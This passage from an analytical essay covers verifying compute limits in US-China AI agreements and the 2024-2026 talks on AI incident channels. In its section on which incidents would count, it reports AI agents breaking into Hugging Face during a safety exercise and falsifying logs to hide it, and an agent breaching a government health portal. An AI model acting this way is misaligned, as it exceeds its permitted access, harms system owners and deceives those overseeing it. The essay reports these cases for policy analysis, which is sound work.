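Random sampling keeps the fourth step practical. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the pieces, repeating 60 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one false piece.

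A simpler check would work for small sites. In 50 days, 10,000 H100s running nonstop could do at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, even in fast 8-bit arithmetic. If monitors confirmed that a site had no more than 10,000 such chips and worked on the model for at most 50 days, they could rule out a breach there without seeing the model. They would learn a ceiling for one site but not the national total. They would still need to know that the developer had not continued the run elsewhere.

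### What a passed check leaves unproven

Much of the verification technology is not ready. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data center computing after a few years of serious work, but not now. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed sharply about security features built into chips. The most optimistic expected large-scale production within two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought states could never use such features to check on each other.

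Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced confidential computing features, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. The US and Chinese governments would also have to trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues note that no one can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so each government would have trouble ruling out a hidden function in the other country's chips. Harack's team therefore prefers separate monitoring devices, which the two countries could design and manufacture together using older, simpler technology.

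Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), finds that proving how someone trained a model is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a given answer. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) keeps the weights secret but requires the developer to disclose the model's design, including its size. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a less demanding way to record training that anyone can check, but it works only if the developer can't tamper with the recording software on its own machines.

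Even a perfect proof about the declared run does not show what else the same chips did. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. Repeating the declared work under the tightest conditions cut the possible hidden share to about 6 percent.

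Hidden chips are the biggest problem for verification. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work took place, checking that it followed the rules, accounting for all other use of known data centers, and finding unknown ones. A cheat will exploit whichever task the monitors do worst. If they would catch a false training record 95 percent of the time but find a secret data center only 30 percent of the time, their chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30 percent.

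According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. At 30 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 would take 39 days. A state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Developers would not need a large site if they learned to spread one run over twenty such clusters with little loss of speed. Scher and Thiergart therefore want monitors to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for buildings.

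### Would privacy protection hide the shortage?

Privacy-protecting checks partly answer the weaker side's objection. They could keep a model's weights, its training data and its developer's methods secret, and passing a check on one run would not reveal how many chips China had. Harack and colleagues say that a check revealing only compliance might avoid the conflict between transparency and security altogether.

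Even if a declared training run passes inspection, a country could still be conducting a secret one. Harack and colleagues note that the more of its known chip supply a country accounts for, the fewer chips it could be using secretly. Monitors therefore have a reason to ask for the total, which China has the most reason to hide. China could disclose its inventory only to the neutral center, which would compare it with chipmakers' production records and report whether they matched. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have to supply its own output figures, and smuggled chips would count as a mismatch unless Washington agreed beforehand to overlook them.

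Reliable checks would also let Washington learn more when China reports nothing. At present, if Beijing sends no notices of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, Chinese labs may be doing none or doing them secretly. If monitors could catch nearly every undeclared run, a lack of notices would show that no Chinese lab was training at that scale. Washington would then see how far behind China was in large training runs without learning anything about its models or data centers.

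Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. ChinaTalk's range for China's total is 3 million H100-equivalents wide. If monitors could keep asking whether the total was above the middle of the remaining range, five answers would narrow the range to less than 100,000. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

Daley also argues that a series of reports meant only to show compliance could reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and that records of when chips were available could show how reliable a country's hardware is. Even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model is due if combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Better AI tools could later extract more from the same stored records. Daley cites research that has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited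 tasks, but says no one has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

China could ask to report ranges instead of exact numbers. Washington would learn nothing new from a range as wide as ChinaTalk's. If China declared between 2 and 3 million H100-equivalents, it would still hide much of its shortage, but the uncertainty of up to a million chips could conceal enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. A narrower range would give more assurance but hide less. The necessary mathematics already exists for smaller problems. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it kept to its limits on training data while disclosing only rough counts.

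An agreement could require countries to report only sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. China would lose little because satellites can find most such sites anyway, yet monitors would learn which ones were operating. But smaller sites, which are the hardest to find, would be exempt. A country could also cheat by splitting a forbidden run between known and hidden chips, staying below the threshold for each. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the intended limit to prevent this, which would require China to disclose more of its ordinary activity.

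Delayed disclosure would work better for chip inventories than for training runs. Washington could not tell from a year-old inventory how much foreign memory China had left, but most of the listed chips would still be in use, so monitors could compare the list with production records. The inventory would omit the newest chips, which could be a large share, since Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips already inside China. A delayed report on a training run would be much less useful, because it might arrive after the run had ended. Daley writes that learning of a forbidden run at that point gives monitors information but no warning.

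## What disclosure has China accepted or refused on AI so far?

Since 2024 China has agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States, to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands, and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. None of these agreements requires it to disclose anything about its chips, training runs or unreleased models. But Washington is not known to have asked for such information in the talks, so China has had few such requests to refuse.

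### From Geneva to the white paper

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. In separate accounts afterward, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China had agreed to exchange views but not to report anything, and no second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025.

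In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) describes this as an earlier version of a wider promise about military AI that Xi and President Donald Trump discussed in 2026. The nuclear promise is about intentions, which China has always been more willing to disclose than capabilities. Outsiders cannot check it, because whether a computer recommends a launch or orders one may depend on secret software and the habits of a few officers.

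China also gave up little by making this promise. It plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation and has long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it has less need for a machine that can launch them within minutes. That could change if China comes to rely on firing its new silo missiles on warning of an attack.

The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper calls for nuclear transparency to stay voluntary and is similarly general about military AI. It urges states, above all the major powers, to be prudent and keep the technology under human control, but it offers no figures, notices or inspections. China has been more guarded about military AI than about civilian models. Because its armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities, disclosure about one sector can reveal something about the other.

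### The September 2026 agreement

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept, but it agreed within a week.

The talks had also moved from the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva meeting to Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, who discussed AI during negotiations on tariffs and investment. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trade negotiators could in principle exchange a disclosure for a concession on something else. But the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, so China could not get the concession it would most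 want.

Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. Both set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange will take place in November 2026 according to the Chinese text, and by November according to the American one.

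The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Superintelligence, as researchers use the word, does not exist yet, so under that definition the American text would cover no incidents. Nobody seems to intend that reading, but the different names could easily lead the two governments to disagree later about what the texts cover.

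Neither text says what China would have to disclose. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

On September 28 a foreign reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China was changing its position. China had favored broad international cooperation, including ethical rules and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the new channel looked more like the narrow American approach of warnings between particular parties. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, but he did not say whether China's position had changed.

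### Which incidents would count

One possible test case is an American mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report published two days before Bessent's proposal. In the spring, during the US-Iran conflict, American military intelligence analysts had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

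The Huxiu commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, but its only evidence is the order of the dates, and neither government has linked the two. The case still shows that an incident channel could be uncomfortable for the stronger side. If such errors counted as incidents, Washington would have to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot.

According to Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side can set the reporting threshold alone. It says China insists on equal terms so that the Americans do not control the definition. This is one commentator's account, but state-linked media raised similar questions. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. People on the Chinese negotiating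 side told the account that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

Yuyuan Tantian then argued that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. It said the channel must not remain a verbal promise, because without reports nobody could collect cases and learn how the risks develop. This is commentary, not a negotiating position, but China's government would be unlikely to let an outlet so close to it call for penalties if it considered incident reports a trap.

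American specialists gave the US government broadcaster VOA several definitions of what would trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. These definitions would produce very different numbers of reports. Triolo's would include a harmless intrusion into a website, which Chan's would exclude, and Sisson's includes attacks that the attacking state would never report.

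Recent incidents show how hard it could be for either government to prove that an AI intrusion was an accident. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A short notice calling it an accident would not be enough, since a real attacker could send the same message. The sender would have to add logs or technical details about the agent. Those details might expose security weaknesses, and if the agent had falsified the logs, an honest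 notice could still be wrong. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

A government deciding whether to report an AI incident would have to weigh the harm of reporting it against the risk that a rival mistakes it for an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embarrassment and exposed weaknesses from a report do 5 units of harm, and that such a mistake would do 100. The government gains by reporting when the chance of the mistake is above 5 percent. The chance would be well above that if an agent shut down a foreign hospital, but below it if an agent escaped its test environment in a Chinese lab and never reached a foreign network. Governments would therefore use a voluntary channel mostly to report incidents that the other side had already noticed or was about to discover.

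Penalties for not reporting incidents would help only if someone could discover the unreported ones. With a penalty of 20, a government would report a contained incident when the chance of discovery was above 25 percent. Suppose journalists and former employees would reveal half of unreported incidents in the United States, while outsiders would learn of only a tenth in China. The same rule would then lead Washington to report but let Beijing stay silent. Equal terms would favor China here, although in nuclear arms control it has rejected them and asked the countries with the largest arsenals to act first.

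As Bessent described the channel, each government could quickly alert the other when one of its own country's models caused serious trouble, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what its users do with it, so Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing about an attack like the DeepSeek-aided ones that CrowdStrike reported.

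Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and would need technical staff to handle them. China's government can order companies to report without waiting for a legislature to act, but if it did, it could no longer say it had not known about an incident.

### What November added

Bessent gave more details of the plan in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that he gave no start date and did not explain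 how officials would handle the alerts. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

Exchanging testing practices would be new, though the exchange need not include any results. Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would demand more of both governments, because if they agreed on such duties, each could ask the other for evidence that its companies had met them, and the problems of inspection would return.

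Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders had announced no major breakthrough. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said it was good to have at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

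The next day Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account referred to human control in general and, as Centrum.cz noted, did not mention limits on military systems.

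Xi may have accepted the rule in conversation, or Bessent may have restated a general remark more precisely. The difference matters little for disclosure, because TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. They had not said which operations were major or how much a person would have to do, so a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in one minute might count as involved.

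The next round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. On November 24, Caixin still described it as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for November 27 and were preparing for it through the trade talks. If it took place as planned, its results are not publicly known.

### What each side has refused

The record is easier to read if the two governments' positions stand side by side.

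| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Talks about AI risks | Agreed in 2024 and 2026 | Agreed in 2024 and 2026 |
| Warnings about incidents | Accepted the idea | Proposed it |
| Exchange of testing practice | No known commitment | Bessent expects it |
| Human involvement in major military operations | General statement on human control | Bessent says both leaders agreed |
| Chip controls as a subject of the AI talks | Objects to the controls | Kept them out |
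| Chip counts and inspections | No known offer or refusal | No known offer or request |
| Slower AI development | State media suspect containment | Trump opposes it |

Some of the gaps are American choices. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He said China took the same position, but Xi said publicly that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

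The United States has also refused to yield on export controls. Its new limits on remote access to advanced chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) found no mention of chips in the Chinese account of the meeting. Beijing thus kept its AI talks with Washington going even though it had won nothing on export controls, which it had raised in Geneva two years earlier.

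China's reluctance is harder to see. It did not adopt Trump's term, has not publicly confirmed the exchange of testing practice, and still prefers the United Nations. Huxiu also notes that China had not clearly said who would run its end of the channel. These are signs of caution, but none is a refusal to disclose a particular fact. China might well refuse to provide a chip inventory, given the damage that would do, but no such request is publicly known.

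### What the weaker-side argument predicts

No Chinese official or scholar quoted in the official texts and news reports of these talks has argued that China must hide its AI capabilities because it is behind. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Global Times interviewed Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, and He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank. They talked about Taiwan, the new chip rules and carrying out the leaders' agreements, but not about AI disclosure or inspections.

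Chinese critics of the American laboratories' calls to slow AI development come closer to arguing that transparency favors the strong. They see a slowdown as a means of containment, because Anthropic's chief executive wanted to keep denying chips to China. But they are objecting to limits on development and the denial of chips, and China could do that even if both countries published everything about their AI. Those who attribute China's interest in AI arms control to its weakness are mostly American critics, such as Dodge and Hochberg.

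One reason for the silence may be that the argument is embarrassing in AI. China can present a small nuclear arsenal as proof of restraint, so it can admit to having few warheads without much embarrassment. To argue that its weakness in chips entitles it to secrecy, officials would have to admit a shortage caused by US export controls, which would undercut their claim that the controls have failed. Another possible reason is that nobody has yet asked them to justify keeping a particular number secret.

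Washington proposed the channel, as we would expect if strong states want openness and weak ones resist it, but Beijing agreed within days instead of objecting. Wu Riqiang's version of the argument, that a weaker state can safely disclose anything that does not help a rival strike, fits this better. Incident notices and talks about testing do not reveal which foreign machines Huawei needs or how much memory it has left. Their main risks are embarrassment and the exposure of some security flaws, and the United States faces those risks too.

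China also wanted to stop Washington from tightening chip controls further and to preserve a trade truce, so it may have been agreeable about AI for reasons that have little to do with transparency. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the Straits Times that Trump was Xi's best option and that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. This approach does not seem to have worked very well, given the new rules of November 16, but Beijing may have expected worse without the talks.

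American confidence probably also made the talks easier. Chan told the Straits Times that Trump had more freedom to approve them because he believed the United States was ahead. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

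### Cheap promises

China's acceptance of these steps is weak evidence that it would accept more, because a very secretive government would probably have accepted them too. For example, a government willing to open up might agree to a dialogue 95 percent of the time, and a secretive one 85 percent of the time. An observer who thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability that China is willing to open up only from 50 to 53 percent after China agreed to one.

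Agreeing to inspections would be much stronger evidence that a government is willing to disclose. If a willing government would agree 40 percent of the time and a secretive one 5 percent, an observer who began with a 50 percent estimate that the government was willing should raise it to 89 percent. A refusal would lower the estimate only to 39 percent, since most willing governments would also refuse. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

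China also makes such agreements with countries that are not competing with it for leadership in AI. In November 2026, China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. The formula closely resembles the one China accepted with the United States.

The United States could also make its offers without being prepared to disclose much. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for November was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. This could still help in a crisis, because officials who already know each other can reach one another faster. But neither government would learn much about how open the other is prepared to be. A Chinese notice about a laboratory failure that nobody abroad had detected would be better evidence of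 openness, since a secretive government would have little reason to send it.
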